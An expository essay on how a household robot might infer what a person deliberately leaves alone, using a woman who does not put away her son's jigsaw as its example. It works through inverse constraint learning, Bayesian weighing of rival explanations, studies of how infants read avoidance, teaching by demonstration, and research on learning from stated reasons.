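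The difference matters when a constraint learned from one agent is applied to another. A heavy lorry needs more room to stop than a small car, so a constraint learned from the car's driver would let the lorry get too close. Similarly, the woman in the living room can stop with her foot an inch from the jigsaw, but a household robot that needs two feet to stop would run over it if it copied her margin.

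Another line of work reduces what the learner has to know or try out. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning usually has the learner experiment, and it may break the very constraint it is trying to learn. The other main approach, which grew out of Chou and colleagues' work, examines the demonstrations mathematically and needs no experiments, but usually requires exact equations for how the robot moves. It uses the fact that at the best permitted choice, any small change that would improve the reward must run into a constraint. This can be written as

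λ · c = 0,

where c is zero at the edge of what is permitted and negative inside it, and λ measures how hard the task is pushing against that edge. If the demonstrator is well inside the permitted area, c isn't zero, so λ must be. If λ is positive, the demonstrator is right at the edge. In effect, λ is the forgone gain for a very small step over the line.

Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) combine the two approaches in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*. Their program learns from the demonstrations how the robot moves, then uses this to generate small departures that would have earned more reward. It treats these as examples of what the demonstrator was ruling out, without anyone having to carry them out. The researchers report that in simulation this learned constraints more safely and from less data than earlier methods that also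 avoid experimenting. This would be useful in a household, where a robot should not have to break up a jigsaw to find out whether it matters.

Passive watching may also need a great many demonstrations, as we would expect from the numbers for small p. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) therefore has the learner seek out informative demonstrations instead of relying on those it is given, and tests this on a simulated quadcopter and a real robot arm.

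The assumption that has changed least is that the learner already knows the reward. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) still assumes this, as do Zhang and colleagues in their main experiments, though they consider an unknown reward in an appendix. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) criticises earlier work for assuming a fully known reward and a single type of demonstrator. Its method sorts demonstrators into groups and learns each group's aims, along with the constraints they all share. In a family where one parent likes a clear table and the other doesn't mind clutter, it might find that both leave the jigsaw alone. If only the mother left it alone, the method would presumably have more trouble, because it looks for constraints that everyone observes.

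### What the learner has to know already

The accuracy of the Bayes factor depends on the model of what the woman would have done without the constraint, which has to include how consistently she pursues her task. Scobee and Sastry's full formula multiplies every reward by a number β, which is high for someone who nearly always picks the best option and zero for someone who acts at random. If β for the woman's tidying is half what we assumed, a forgone gain of 2 counts as 1, and the factor for one evening falls from 8.4 to 3.7.

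The model also needs a list of her options. The list must leave out those she didn't really have, since someone who never noticed the jigsaw or couldn't have moved it would leave the same record. The answer then depends on how finely we divide the remaining options. Suppose boxing up the jigsaw and leaving it are equally good for the task. If we list one way of boxing it up, the factor is 2. If we list nine, such as sweeping the pieces in from the left or lifting them by the handful, each adds its own weight to the sum and the factor becomes 10, even though the woman has done nothing different. Because of this weakness in the formula, a factor taken from a model of individual movements needs checking against how often people actually do the thing in question.

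The assumption that the reward is known is the hardest one to meet in a living room. Peng and Billard defend it by saying that robots often have simple aims, such as taking the shortest path. Chou and colleagues make it because otherwise they couldn't tell whether a demonstrator was avoiding something or just doing what served the task best. In the woman's case, the question is similarly whether she leaves the jigsaw for her son's sake or because she doesn't care whether the table is clear.

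Suppose we think it equally likely that a clear table is worth a good deal to her (d = 2) and that it isn't worth the trouble (d = −3). If nothing rules out boxing up the jigsaw, she leaves it with probability 0.12 in the first case and 0.95 in the second. The average is 0.54, so one evening gives a factor of about 1.9, compared with 8.4 if we knew that she wanted the table clear. After fourteen evenings the factor is still only about 4, because we would also expect someone who doesn't mind a cluttered table to leave the jigsaw alone for a fortnight.

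## What else could explain the same not-doing?

The woman may not mind clutter, but the same recording has several other possible explanations. In some she never refrained from anything, and in others she refrained for reasons that have little to do with the jigsaw or her son.

We can find rival explanations by letting each of Clarke's five conditions for refraining fail in turn. The woman may have been unable to box up the jigsaw because the box was missing. Or the box may have been under the sofa, but she thought it had gone out with the recycling and didn't know she could use it. She may have had no intention of leaving the jigsaw out, because she meant to put it away and forgot. Something other than her intention may have stopped her, if she decided to leave it out, forgot that decision by nine o'clock, and was reaching for the box when a phone call kept her talking until bedtime. Or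 she may never have noticed the jigsaw.

Indifference is probably the most common reason the intention is missing. A woman who sees the jigsaw but doesn't care what happens to it puts it away on some evenings and not on others.

Effort, habit and deference are harder to deal with because they can satisfy all five conditions. A tired woman looks at several hundred jigsaw pieces, decides she can't face boxing them up, and sits down. She has refrained, but only to spare herself a chore. Another woman may wipe round that end of the table out of habit, because a sewing machine stood there for years. A third may leave the jigsaw alone because her visiting mother-in-law insists that nobody move other people's things without asking. She thinks the rule is silly but follows it to keep the peace. Her refraining does express something she cares about, but a robot that took it for respect for her son's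 wishes would be wrong about what that is.

Economists have to deal with several of these rival explanations when they study people who could have been generous and did nothing. *Is there an omission effect in prosocial behavior?* points out that staying passive usually takes less time and effort than acting, for instance when acting means filling in an organ donation form. People may also stay passive because they ran out of time or didn't realise they had a choice, in which case their passivity need not express a preference.

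### Five evenings and a glance

We can compare the rival explanations using Bayes' rule. We start with a probability for each explanation (its prior), multiply it by the probability of what we saw if that explanation is true, and rescale the products so they add up to one. The rescaled numbers are called posteriors.

Take just three explanations, with invented priors. Restraint has a prior of 0.3, not noticing has 0.2 and indifference has 0.5. A woman showing restraint always leaves the jigsaw, and so does one who doesn't notice it. An indifferent woman leaves it on half of evenings. Suppose also that not noticing persists, so that a woman who overlooks the jigsaw on the first evening overlooks it on all of them. After five identical evenings, the products are

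restraint: 0.3 × 1⁵ = 0.3

not noticing: 0.2 × 1⁵ = 0.2

indifference: 0.5 × 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.016.

They add up to about 0.516, and dividing each by that total gives the posteriors in the fourth column below.

| Explanation | Prior | After one evening | After five evenings | After five evenings and a glance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restraint | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.88 |
| Not noticing | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.07 |
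| Indifference | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

Repetition nearly eliminates indifference, which started as the most probable explanation, because each evening doubles the odds against it, just as each evening doubled the Bayes factor for a constraint. But the odds of restraint over not noticing are still 3 to 2, as they were at the start. Fifty more evenings wouldn't change them, because both explanations predict the same result every evening with certainty.

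One glance at the jigsaw helps much more. Suppose a woman showing restraint would glance at it with probability 0.8, and one who hasn't noticed it would happen to look that way with probability 0.1. The glance is then eight times as probable under restraint, and the odds of restraint against not noticing rise from 3:2 to 12:1. The last column also assumes that an indifferent woman would glance as often as one showing restraint. On that assumption, the glance shows only that she saw the jigsaw, so it doesn't help us distinguish restraint from indifference. If we had seen the glance on the first evening and nothing since, indifference would still have a probability of 0.43.

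The figure of 0.8 is high for a woman who has worked around the jigsaw for a fortnight and hardly thinks about it any more. If she looks at it on only three evenings in ten, a glance moves the odds to 4.5 to 1 in favour of restraint, instead of 12 to 1. If she would look with probability 0.8, an evening on which she doesn't look moves the odds from 3 to 2 in favour of restraint to 3 to 1 against.

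The assumption that not noticing persists matters just as much. A jigsaw in the middle of a table is hard to miss, although people do stop seeing things that have been in the same place for weeks. Suppose instead that the woman would box it up as soon as she noticed it, and has an independent four-in-five chance of overlooking it each evening. Her chance of overlooking it five times running is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, so five evenings without any glance would already favour restraint by more than 4 to 1.

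Besides a glance, the state of the table could show that the woman saw the jigsaw. People often infer states of mind from what somebody leaves behind. In *Mental state inference from indirect evidence through Bayesian event reconstruction*, Lopez-Brau, Kwon and Jara-Ettinger give two examples: we infer from a chewed-up pencil that someone was anxious, and from an open door that someone left in a hurry. If the table is clean right up to the edge of the puzzle and dusty underneath, she must have steered the cloth around it, and she could hardly have done that without noticing that something was there.

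The three-way calculation leaves out effort, habit and deference, all of which would be hard to rule out. If the woman is so tired that she leaves the jigsaw alone on 95 evenings out of a hundred, five such evenings cut the probability of that explanation by only about a quarter before rescaling. Deference is even harder to rule out, because a woman who defers to her mother-in-law also sees the jigsaw and leaves it alone every time. If we had given restraint a prior of 0.2 and deference the remaining 0.1, then after five evenings and a glance the 0.88 in the table would divide into 0.59 and 0.29, still a ratio of 2 to 1.

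### Ignorance and weak will

Not noticing is one case of a more general problem in inferring preferences from behaviour. What people do depends on their beliefs as well as their wants, and they don't always do what they think best. Inverse reinforcement learning usually treats departures from the best option as random noise. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, argue that many of these departures are systematic, so treating them as noise leads to mistakes about what people want. For example, a daily smoker who wishes to quit would appear to value smoking.

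Their model still makes better options more probable, but it measures "better" by what the person believes, and it discounts rewards that come later. A reward after a delay d counts for

1/(1 + kd)

of its full value, where k measures how impatient the person is. This is called hyperbolic discounting, and it can make people change their minds as a reward gets closer. With k = 1 and time in days, 100 dollars now beats 110 dollars tomorrow, which count for only 55. But 110 dollars in 31 days (about 3.44) beats 100 dollars in 30 days (about 3.23). When the thirtieth day comes, the person takes the 100 dollars after all. A "naive" person in the model doesn't foresee this change of mind, and a "sophisticated" one does.

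The model then uses what someone did to infer, together, her preferences, beliefs, impatience, degree of foresight and amount of random noise. It tries combinations of these and calculates how probable each would have made her actions.

Evans and colleagues illustrate this with people walking around a small town to find lunch. Alice sets off towards a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop, and goes in. There was a nearer branch of the same doughnut shop when she started, so she probably didn't want doughnuts all along. Her route makes more sense if she is naive, prefers the café, and gave in when the doughnuts were close. Beth takes a longer route that avoids the doughnut shop, and reaches the café. If Beth is sophisticated, her detour resembles the woman's picking up a laundry basket to keep her hands off the puzzle. We can also infer from it roughly how tempted she is. If she liked the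 café only a little, she would have gone for doughnuts, and if she liked it far more than doughnuts, she could have walked past the shop.

But Beth's route also passes a noodle shop, which is closed in one version. She may have wanted noodles without knowing the shop was closed, then settled for the café. So her detour could be explained either by self-restraint or by a mistaken belief that the shop was open.

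Evans and colleagues asked people to explain these routes. In their first experiment, 120 participants knew that the walker had accurate knowledge of the town, and had seen two earlier trips that suggested she liked the café. They rated several explanations on a scale from 1 to 3. They rated giving in to temptation highest for Alice's route and avoiding temptation highest for Beth's. In the second experiment, participants saw no earlier trips, had no assurance about what the walker knew, and wrote their own explanations (31 people for Alice's route and 40 for Beth's). They favoured false beliefs and plain preferences over weak will. Alice, for example, might not have known about the nearer branch, or might have liked the further one better. The model's three most probable kinds of explanation matched the participants'.

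So observers attributed much the same behaviour to self-control when they could rule out ignorance, and more often to ignorance or taste when they couldn't. The experiments also differed in how people answered and slightly in the maps, so we can't attribute the whole change to what participants knew about the walker. Still, Bayesian reasoning would lead us to expect a change like this.

In a third experiment, 50 people watched someone choose doughnuts twice and the café once. Fifty-four per cent concluded that the person preferred the café, close to the model's probability of 0.59. Evans and colleagues give a margin of error of 7 percentage points, but for 50 people each giving one answer, it should be nearer 14. An even split is within either margin, so the result is only weak evidence that most people infer a preference for the café despite the doughnut choices. It does count against the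 idea that people simply assume someone values most what she chooses most often.

Weak will could also explain why the jigsaw is still out, since the woman may keep putting off boxing it up. Suppose boxing it up takes 4 points of effort at once and a clear table is worth 7 points the next day. With k = 1, doing it tonight is worth 7/2 − 4 = −0.5, so she leaves it. Doing it tomorrow looks worth 7/3 − 4/2 ≈ 0.33, so she plans to do it then. Tomorrow she faces the same calculation and puts it off again. Every evening she notices the jigsaw, glances at it, and leaves it, just as a woman showing restraint would, but she would be delighted if the robot boxed it up for her.

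The model can compare only the explanations its designers included, and a mother-in-law is not one of them. In *Mathematical Models of Theory of Mind*, Patrício and Jamshidnejad (2022) start from an earlier model that inferred goals and beliefs together, which they criticise for leaving out emotions, personality and biases. Their own model includes all three, and they tested it with 15 volunteers. Adding hidden causes makes a model more realistic, but it also adds ways to explain the same evening, so a robot with a richer model of the woman should often be less sure why she left the jigsaw.

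### How well do people read what others leave alone?

Evans and colleagues used people's judgments as the standard for their model but hoped later work would find a better one. People seem to find it harder to learn from what others avoid than from what others seek out.

Feiman, Carey and Cushman (2015), in *Infants’ representations of others’ goals*, tested this with seven-month-olds. Babies look longer at what surprises them, so researchers can show them a pattern until they lose interest, then break the pattern and see whether they look longer. Sixteen babies watched a hand that always picked up the same object, say a ball, while the object next to it changed every time. Another sixteen watched the hand always take the changing object and leave the ball. The first group had as much evidence that the hand was approaching the ball as the second had that it was avoiding the ball.

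When the hand that had always taken the ball took something else, 14 of the 16 babies looked longer than when it kept to its pattern. Only 4 of 16 looked longer when the hand that had always avoided the ball picked it up, and on average the babies looked about three and a half seconds less. Among 14-month-olds, who understand much more about other people's aims, only 9 of 16 looked longer when the hand broke its pattern of avoidance, about what we would expect by chance.

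Perhaps babies don't pay attention to things that stay still. To check this, Feiman and colleagues removed the hand and lifted the objects on hidden wires. One object stayed put while a series of others rose and jiggled. When the still object finally rose too, 14 of 16 seven-month-olds looked longer. They could evidently keep track of an object that never moved, so their difficulty was specific to an object that a person never took.

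Feiman and colleagues offer an explanation that applies equally well to a household robot. At any moment, there are far more actions a person isn't performing than actions she is, so checking whether she is avoiding each one on purpose would take far too long and would rarely help predict what she does next. An observer does better to watch what she reaches for. Feiman and colleagues also suggest that avoidance may require the concept *not*, which children don't express in speech until about age two, or later on some accounts.

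All sixteen adults who watched videos of the same displays, eight for each, predicted that the hand would continue its pattern. Of the eight who saw the ball left alone, six explained their prediction with a negative, for instance that the hand "never" touched it. Only two said that the hand was "avoiding" the ball. Saying that the hand never touched the ball describes a mere not-doing, so most of these adults spotted the pattern without saying that anyone was refraining.

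One study suggests that adults also learn less from their own inaction than from their actions. In *The feature-positive effect in the self-perception process* (1982), 52 people rated cartoons as funny or unfunny. In some conditions, they responded only to the funny cartoons or only to the unfunny ones. They inferred less extreme attitudes from not responding than from responding.

Children learn early to rule out two of the rival explanations, "she could not" and "she never noticed", at least when they are interpreting what somebody takes. *Do Great Minds Prefer Alike?* summarizes earlier experiments in which infants expected a person who repeatedly picked up one of two toys to go on choosing it, but not if the second toy was never there. *The Development of Infants' Use of Novel Verbal Information* explains that she might then be reaching for the toy only because there is nothing else to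 reach for. Feiman and colleagues mention that infants of seven and twelve months are also sensitive to whether the person could see the other toy.

In *Unwilling versus unable*, Behne, Carpenter and colleagues studied how infants reacted when a woman who was handing them toys failed to give them one. Sometimes she was unwilling, and teased them with the toy or kept it for herself. Other times she was unable, because she dropped it by accident. Infants aged nine, twelve and eighteen months were more impatient when she was unwilling, but six-month-olds showed no such difference. These infants had more evidence than our robot does, though, because teasing looks different from dropping, while a woman who doesn't box up a jigsaw may look the same whether she can't or won't.

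Slightly older children take effort into account. Jara-Ettinger, Tenenbaum and Schulz (2013) write in *Not so innocent* that adults consider failing to help worse when helping would have been easy. In the journal article *Not So Innocent*, children met two characters who both refused to help, one more competent than the other. The children preferred the more competent one but judged the less competent one to be nicer. Helping would have been harder for her, so her refusal was weaker evidence that she didn't want to help.

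Inferences from an omission also depend on what the observer expects. *Much Ado About Nothing*, a paper on how people think about omissions, describes a normally cheerful colleague who fails to greet you one morning. You might infer that she is under stress, but you would infer nothing if she never greeted anybody. Similarly, a family friend who knows that the woman clears that table every night can infer more from seeing the jigsaw there than a stranger can.

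### Changing the scene

To separate explanations that predict the same evening equally well, we need an evening on which they predict different things, not more recordings of the same one. Suppose guests are coming and the woman could use the table the jigsaw is on. For each rival explanation, the table below lists a further change to the scene. After that change, we would expect her to box up the jigsaw if the rival was the whole explanation, but she would still leave it if she was showing restraint.

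| Why she left the jigsaw | What to change |
|---|---|
| She couldn't box it up | Her son finds the missing box |
| She didn't know she could | Somebody tells her that the box is under the sofa |
| Something else stopped her | The phone doesn't ring |
| She forgot, or never noticed it | There is a dirty cup on top of it |
| She was indifferent | Nothing more, since the guests give her a reason to move it |
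| It was too much effort, or she kept putting it off | Her sister offers to do it |
| Habit | The jigsaw is on the kitchen table, which she normally clears completely |
| Deference | Her mother-in-law goes home |

The sister's offer is the most useful of these changes because it tests several rival explanations at once. It draws the woman's attention to the jigsaw, requires no effort from her, and leaves the search for the box to somebody else. A woman who was tired, indifferent, forgetful or putting it off would say yes. If this woman says "no, leave that", she is almost certainly refraining, though she may be doing so to keep the peace with her mother-in-law.

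Even if we were certain that she was refraining, we wouldn't know whether she was avoiding jigsaws, leaving unfinished work alone or leaving her son's things for him to decide about. The evidence that raised the probability of restraint to 0.88 made all three descriptions more likely together, and so would seeing her refuse her sister's help. To tell them apart, we would have to see both what she does with a finished puzzle and what she does when her son asks her to box up an unfinished one.

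The description and the rival explanations also need separate tests. Suppose her son asks her to box up the puzzle and she does. She could be leaving decisions about his things to him, but her action fits equally well with following her mother-in-law's rule, because the rule only forbids moving other people's things without asking. To tell which, we would have to see what she does with his next unfinished puzzle after her mother-in-law has gone home.

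## How can a teacher make restraint visible?

So far the woman has just been tidying, and the robot has had to work with whatever she happened to do in the evenings. She could also help it learn, for example by letting it record her when leaving the jigsaw alone is inconvenient for her, or by telling it why she has left the jigsaw there.

### Choosing the evening

Staged temptation means recording a demonstrator when the option she avoids would clearly be the easier one. If the woman leaves the table uncleared on one evening when clearing it would make her 2 points better off, that provides as much evidence as leaving it uncleared on about 44 evenings when clearing it would make her 3 points worse off. A dinner for guests would create such a temptation, and she would almost certainly see what is on the table while laying out the food.

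In *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022) describe a program that updates its estimate of the rewards after each demonstration, then picks the next environment for the expert to act in. In one example, an expert walks through a maze to the nearest of three goals while avoiding squares of lava. The program would learn about only one goal if it always used the same maze, but by changing the maze each time, it located all three goals and most of the lava in three rounds.

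The program picks the scene with the largest regret, which is the difference between how well it could do if it knew the true rewards and how well it could do with its present beliefs. Suppose the robot thinks it equally likely that the jigsaw doesn't matter and that disturbing it carries a penalty of 4. On an evening when a clear table is worth nothing, the robot should leave the jigsaw alone either way, so its regret is zero. If a clear table is worth 6, it should clear the table either way, so its regret is again zero. But if a clear table is worth 2, both clearing the table and leaving it have an even chance of being 2 points worse than the best choice. The expected loss is 1 point, the highest for any value of a clear table, so the robot should watch the woman on that evening.

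More temptation therefore isn't always better, but an evening worth 6 points still helps distinguish a penalty of 4 from an absolute rule.

Kleine Buening and colleagues point out that moving objects or adding obstacles may take little effort, whereas human demonstrations are expensive. But a staged scene can mislead the robot. If the woman knows no guests are coming, she gains nothing by clearing the table, and the robot will credit her with resisting a temptation she never felt. It would be better to record her before a real dinner.

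Even when the dinner is real, we can't tell whether she is avoiding jigsaws, leaving unfinished work alone, or leaving decisions about her son's things to him.

### Two evenings that differ in one thing

We can separate these descriptions by using pairs of nearly identical scenes, where she acts in one and holds back in the other. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) uses even numbers to explain why varied examples teach better. The lists 2, 2, 2 and 2, 18, 202 both contain only even numbers, but someone who saw the first list would probably conclude that "even" means "two". A fortnight of evenings with the same jigsaw has a similar problem, because the examples hardly vary.

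Suppose a mother has guests coming on two evenings, and her son's half-finished jigsaw is on the table both times. On Monday he is out, and she leaves the jigsaw where it is and fetches the folding table. On Tuesday he asks her to put the jigsaw away before somebody spills a drink on it, and she boxes it up. If she were avoiding jigsaws or leaving all unfinished work alone, she would have left it there on Tuesday too. Tuesday also shows that she can box it up, so a missing box is unlikely to be why she left it there on Monday.

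The guests matter on both evenings. Without them, a woman who didn't care about the jigsaw might do the same, leaving it on Monday because moving it would be a chore and boxing it up on Tuesday because somebody asked her to.

Another pair of evenings can show whether she is acting from habit. If she clears newspapers from that end of the table on one evening and leaves the jigsaw there on the other, she isn't just in the habit of working around that spot.

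Each pair tests only the difference between its two scenes. If ten features might matter, changing them one at a time takes at least eleven scenes, and trying every combination takes 1,024. The scenes may also differ in ways nobody intended. Her son was at home on Tuesday, so perhaps she boxed up the jigsaw because he was there to help. Recording the pair again with him at home on both evenings would remove that difference, but it would take more of her time.

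### Recordings of what not to do

The woman could also show the robot what she would regard as a mistake. In *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models*, Papadimitriou and Brown (2024) have a person sort recordings into groups such as good, bad and very bad. In the living room, she might rate carrying cups past the jigsaw as good, knocking a few pieces loose as bad, and sweeping the whole puzzle into its box as very bad.

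Their method builds on a standard formula for comparisons. Let A and B be the average rewards per moment in two recordings, where the person has ranked the recording with reward A higher. Leaving out a factor for how consistently people choose, the probability of that ranking is

exp(A − m) / (exp(A − m) + exp(B)).

Here m is a margin. If A is 2 points higher than B, the probability of ranking A above B is 0.88 without a margin and 0.5 with a margin of 2. The program looks for penalties that make the person's rankings probable, so a larger margin pushes it towards larger penalties. The person only has to give the relative sizes of the gaps, such as that the gap between bad and very bad is four times the gap between good and bad.

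This adds information about severity, which is hard to learn by watching someone who never breaks the constraint. In one test, a simulated point moved across a plane with two obstacles, one carrying ten times the penalty of the other. From 60 recordings in each of three groups, the program correctly identified both obstacles, and using margins brought its estimates closer to the true penalties. An earlier method, Bayesian preference learning, also penalized features that should have had no penalty. Papadimitriou and Brown's program avoids this by estimating separately whether each feature is a constraint and how large its penalty is.

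They also compared their program with inverse constraint learning, which alternates between the same two steps as Anwar and colleagues' method. In the comparison, two simulated running robots lost points for crossing a line, and the programs had to locate that line.

| | Inverse constraint learning | Papadimitriou and Brown |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error, two-legged robot (line at 8) | 69.74 | 0.073 |
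| Mean squared error, four-legged robot (line at 10) | 103.37 | 0.20 |
| Running time, two-legged robot | 5.7 hours | 55 minutes |
| Running time, four-legged robot | 6.3 hours | 53 minutes |

Inverse constraint learning misplaced the line by about 8 and 10 units (taking square roots of the errors), which put it near where the robots started. Papadimitriou and Brown's newer program was off by less than half a unit. But it had 100 recordings labelled good and 100 labelled bad, while inverse constraint learning had 200 supposedly good recordings, some of which crossed the line. The good and bad labels probably account for at least part of the improvement.

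Someone has to produce the bad recordings. Papadimitriou and Brown ran all their experiments in simulation, where trained programs did this, but in a household somebody would have to break up a jigsaw. The woman could use an old puzzle that nobody wants, or rank animations instead. The method also needs the reward for the task itself, which is as hard to specify here as it was for the methods that learn from good behaviour alone.

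Ranking recordings rules out several rival explanations for why the teacher left the jigsaw alone, because it shows how she judges the result, not just what she did that evening. If she had left it alone only because she was tired, she wouldn't object to a recording in which the robot boxes it up. If she ranks that recording as very bad, then tiredness, a missing box and failing to notice the jigsaw can't be the whole explanation.

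### Showing and doing

People change what they do when they know that someone is learning from them. Ho and colleagues asked 60 people to move around a grid of coloured tiles to reach a goal. White tiles were safe, but orange, purple and cyan tiles could each be safe or lose the participant 2 points. All the participants knew which colours were safe. Half just did the task, while the others also knew that another person would watch their route and use it to work out which tiles to avoid on a new grid.

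People who were just doing the task took efficient routes. Those who were demonstrating it took detours across several safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when white ones were available, and went back and forth between safe tiles. On average, they returned to an already visited tile 1.38 times, compared with 0.10 times for people just doing the task. By deliberately stepping on everything safe, they made the colours they avoided stand out. A standard inverse reinforcement learning program also learned the rewards better from the demonstrators' routes, although its designers had not built it to account for teaching.

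A later paper, *Communication in Action* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2020), tested whether human observers benefit too. When observers watched someone showing, the odds that they judged a colour correctly were about 1.5 times as high as when they watched someone doing. Telling observers that the person was trying to communicate raised the odds by a factor of only 1.14. In another experiment, people who were showing that certain tiles would let them jump over danger took more risky jumps to make this clear, even though they lost 10 points if they landed on a dangerous tile.

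The woman might teach the robot by clearing everything else off the table, wiping right up to the edge of the puzzle, and holding her hand over the pieces before drawing it back. The pause would help only if the engineers' filters kept it. But a living room has far more objects than a grid has colours, and she can't touch every object the robot may move, so she needs some idea of which ones it is unsure about.

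She might also catch the robot's attention first. Ho and colleagues discuss an earlier experiment in which an adult, while tidying up, put a magnetic block on some paperclips. Four-year-olds explored similar blocks more when the adult said "Look, watch this" than when the adult placed the block deliberately but didn't address them. The teacher could use a similar cue to signal that the robot can learn something from what she is about to leave alone.

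A robot that expects teaching can infer too much from the behaviour of someone who isn't teaching. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, give the example of a person who can reach her goal by walking on grass or on pavement. If grass is allowed and she isn't teaching, she is equally likely to take either route, so seeing her on the pavement gives a Bayes factor of only 2 in favour of a rule against walking on grass. If she is teaching, she would walk on the grass to show that it is allowed, so seeing her on the pavement makes it certain that grass is forbidden. If there is a 70 per cent chance that she is teaching, the factor is about 6.7.

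Milli and Dragan prove that, when a person and a robot share the same goal, it is safer for the robot to mistake a teacher for someone just doing the task than the other way round. If the person is just doing the task, a robot that assumes so responds as well as possible, and a robot that assumes teaching can't do better. If the person starts teaching in a way that suits the first robot, that robot does at least as well as before.

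They then tested this on data from the grid of coloured tiles. As the proof predicts, the robot that assumed teaching did worst with people who were only doing the task. It also did slightly worse than the other robot with people the experimenters had asked to teach, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. Only 70 per cent of those people fitted the model of a teacher better than the model of someone doing the task. People evidently differ in how they teach, and some may hardly change what they do when they teach.

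The household robot should therefore be slow to assume that the woman is teaching. It can still learn from her detours and careful wiping, but it shouldn't conclude that everything she didn't touch is off limits.

### Giving the reason

The woman could also say "never box up that jigsaw". This instruction covers future evenings, and nobody has to stage a dinner or break up a puzzle. How far it extends depends on whether she gives a reason.

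*Flexibly Instructable Agents* (Huffman and Laird, 1995) describes Instructo-Soar, a program that learned to control a simulated robot from typed instructions. When an instructor told it never to grasp green blocks, it simulated grasping one. It predicted a bad result because of the prohibition, but nothing in its knowledge explained why holding a green block would be bad, so it prompted the instructor for a reason.

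If the instructor answered "Trust me", the program assumed that holding a green block was itself the bad result, and learned never to grasp green blocks. If the instructor answered that green blocks are explosive, the program added this to its knowledge, which already included the fact that touching an explosive object could set it off. The simulated grasp now ended badly, so the program learned to avoid grasping anything explosive. If the instructor later mentioned that blue blocks were explosive too, it would avoid grasping those without another prohibition.

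The instructor gave the same prohibition in both cases, and the program did the same thing with green blocks. The reason supplied the description under which the program should leave them alone. A demonstration in which somebody avoids a single green explosive block can't supply that description, because "green" and "explosive" both fit the block.

In the living room, the instruction "never box up that jigsaw, trust me" applies to only one jigsaw. The explanation "it's for him to decide what happens to it" also applies to her son's drawings, and it allows the robot to box up the jigsaw when he asks. The robot can draw these conclusions only if it already has some knowledge of what it means for a decision to be someone else's, just as Instructo-Soar needed knowledge about explosions.

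Information about the result also helped Instructo-Soar when an instructor led it through the steps of grasping an explosive block without using the word "grasp". The program would close its gripper around the block, recognise the bad situation, open the gripper again and learn not to close it in such cases. Opening it would be too late with a real explosive, but the example shows why a reason is more useful than a list of forbidden movements, since a robot given the reason for protecting a jigsaw also has grounds not to tip the table.

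### When a model supplies the words

The woman may be out, or may not want to answer questions about everything in the room. In *Inferring the Unspoken*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could instead infer a person's preference from what the person did. They built the test from 290 household preferences in simulated rooms. In each case, the model received three unlabelled demonstrations, a new scene, and an instruction that left the preference out, such as "Prepare an apple". It had to state the relevant preference and then plan what to do.

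Gemini-3.1-Pro, a leading model, received the demonstrations as video. It correctly identified about 63 per cent of preferences about where to put things or how to handle them, and 52 per cent of preferences about the order of tasks. Without the demonstrations, it identified 32 and 14 per cent. GPT-5.5, which received exact logs of the scenes and actions instead of video, identified 92 and 78 per cent. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to lie in working out from the video what the person is doing.

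Putting the preference into words before planning also improved the plans. Xu and colleagues counted how many steps they would have to insert, delete or replace to turn a model's plan into the correct one. For preferences about placing and handling things, Gemini's average fell from 8.72 when it planned directly from the demonstrations to 4.28 when it stated a preference first. When the researchers gave it the correct preference, the average was 0.16, so Gemini could usually follow preferences of this kind once it knew them.

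These figures may be too optimistic for restraint. Xu and colleagues' examples are mostly of things people do, such as washing fruit before cutting it. The example closest to restraint, filling something only halfway, belongs to a group of preferences that their main experiments left out. Someone washing an apple is easy to see in a video, but there may be no particular moment that shows her leaving a jigsaw alone.

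The model can fill such gaps from general knowledge. Even without demonstrations, GPT-5.5 named 82 per cent of the preferences about placing and handling things. For the jigsaw, it might guess that parents tend to leave a child's puzzle for the child to finish. That would be sensible for this family, but the model would probably make the same guess about a family where the mother is doing the puzzle and can't wait to put it away. The guess therefore adds no new evidence about the woman, though it gives her something to correct.

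### Can we trust a stated reason?

One objection is that people's explanations are often incomplete and sometimes made up afterwards. Xu and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that people seldom spell out their preferences and partly construct them while choosing. The woman may have left the jigsaw alone without much thought, and come up with her son's wishes as a reason only when the robot asked.

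An incomplete reason can mislead a robot that takes it literally. If she says "because it isn't finished", the robot may box up the jigsaw as soon as the last piece is in, though her son wanted to show it to his grandmother. Instructo-Soar had this weakness, since it turned statements such as "green blocks are explosive" directly into rules. But in other cases, such as when it learned that a button turned on a light, it listed the conditions it had inferred for this, and the instructor could add that the button had to be red. The household robot could likewise ask whether it may put the jigsaw away once the last piece is in.

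We can also treat a stated reason as evidence and test it against what she does. Suppose the three descriptions start out equally probable, and she says she is leaving her son's things so that he can decide what to do with them. If people give their real reason 70 per cent of the time and each of the other two 15 per cent of the time, the probability that she has given her real reason is 0.70. Her son then asks her to box up the unfinished puzzle. Suppose the probability that she would do so is 0.9 if her stated reason is the real one and 0.1 otherwise. The probability that she gave her real reason rises to 0.95 if she boxes it up and falls to 0.21 if she refuses.

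If she would give the same answer whatever her real reason was, perhaps because it sounds kind, her answer is no evidence for that description, and the robot has to rely on what she does. The robot can still use her answer to decide which evenings to look at, and may get from it a description it would not otherwise have considered.

Almost none of these remedies can rule out deference. A woman who is keeping the peace with her mother-in-law can still rank recordings, give demonstrations and state reasons that fit her mother-in-law's rule. Asking her when her mother-in-law isn't there would help.

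| Remedy | Rival explanations it can remove | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Staged temptation | Indifference, effort, not noticing | A missing box, habit, deference, all three descriptions |
| Contrasting pairs | A missing box, habit, descriptions that predict the same action in both scenes | Deference, unintended differences between the scenes |
| Ranked recordings | A missing box, not noticing, indifference, effort, habit | Deference, descriptions that fit the same ranking |
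| Demonstrations made to teach | Not noticing, forgetting, indifference | Deference, doubt about whether she was teaching |
| Her own reason | Any of them, if the reason is true and complete | Rationalisation, missing details, deference she won't admit to |
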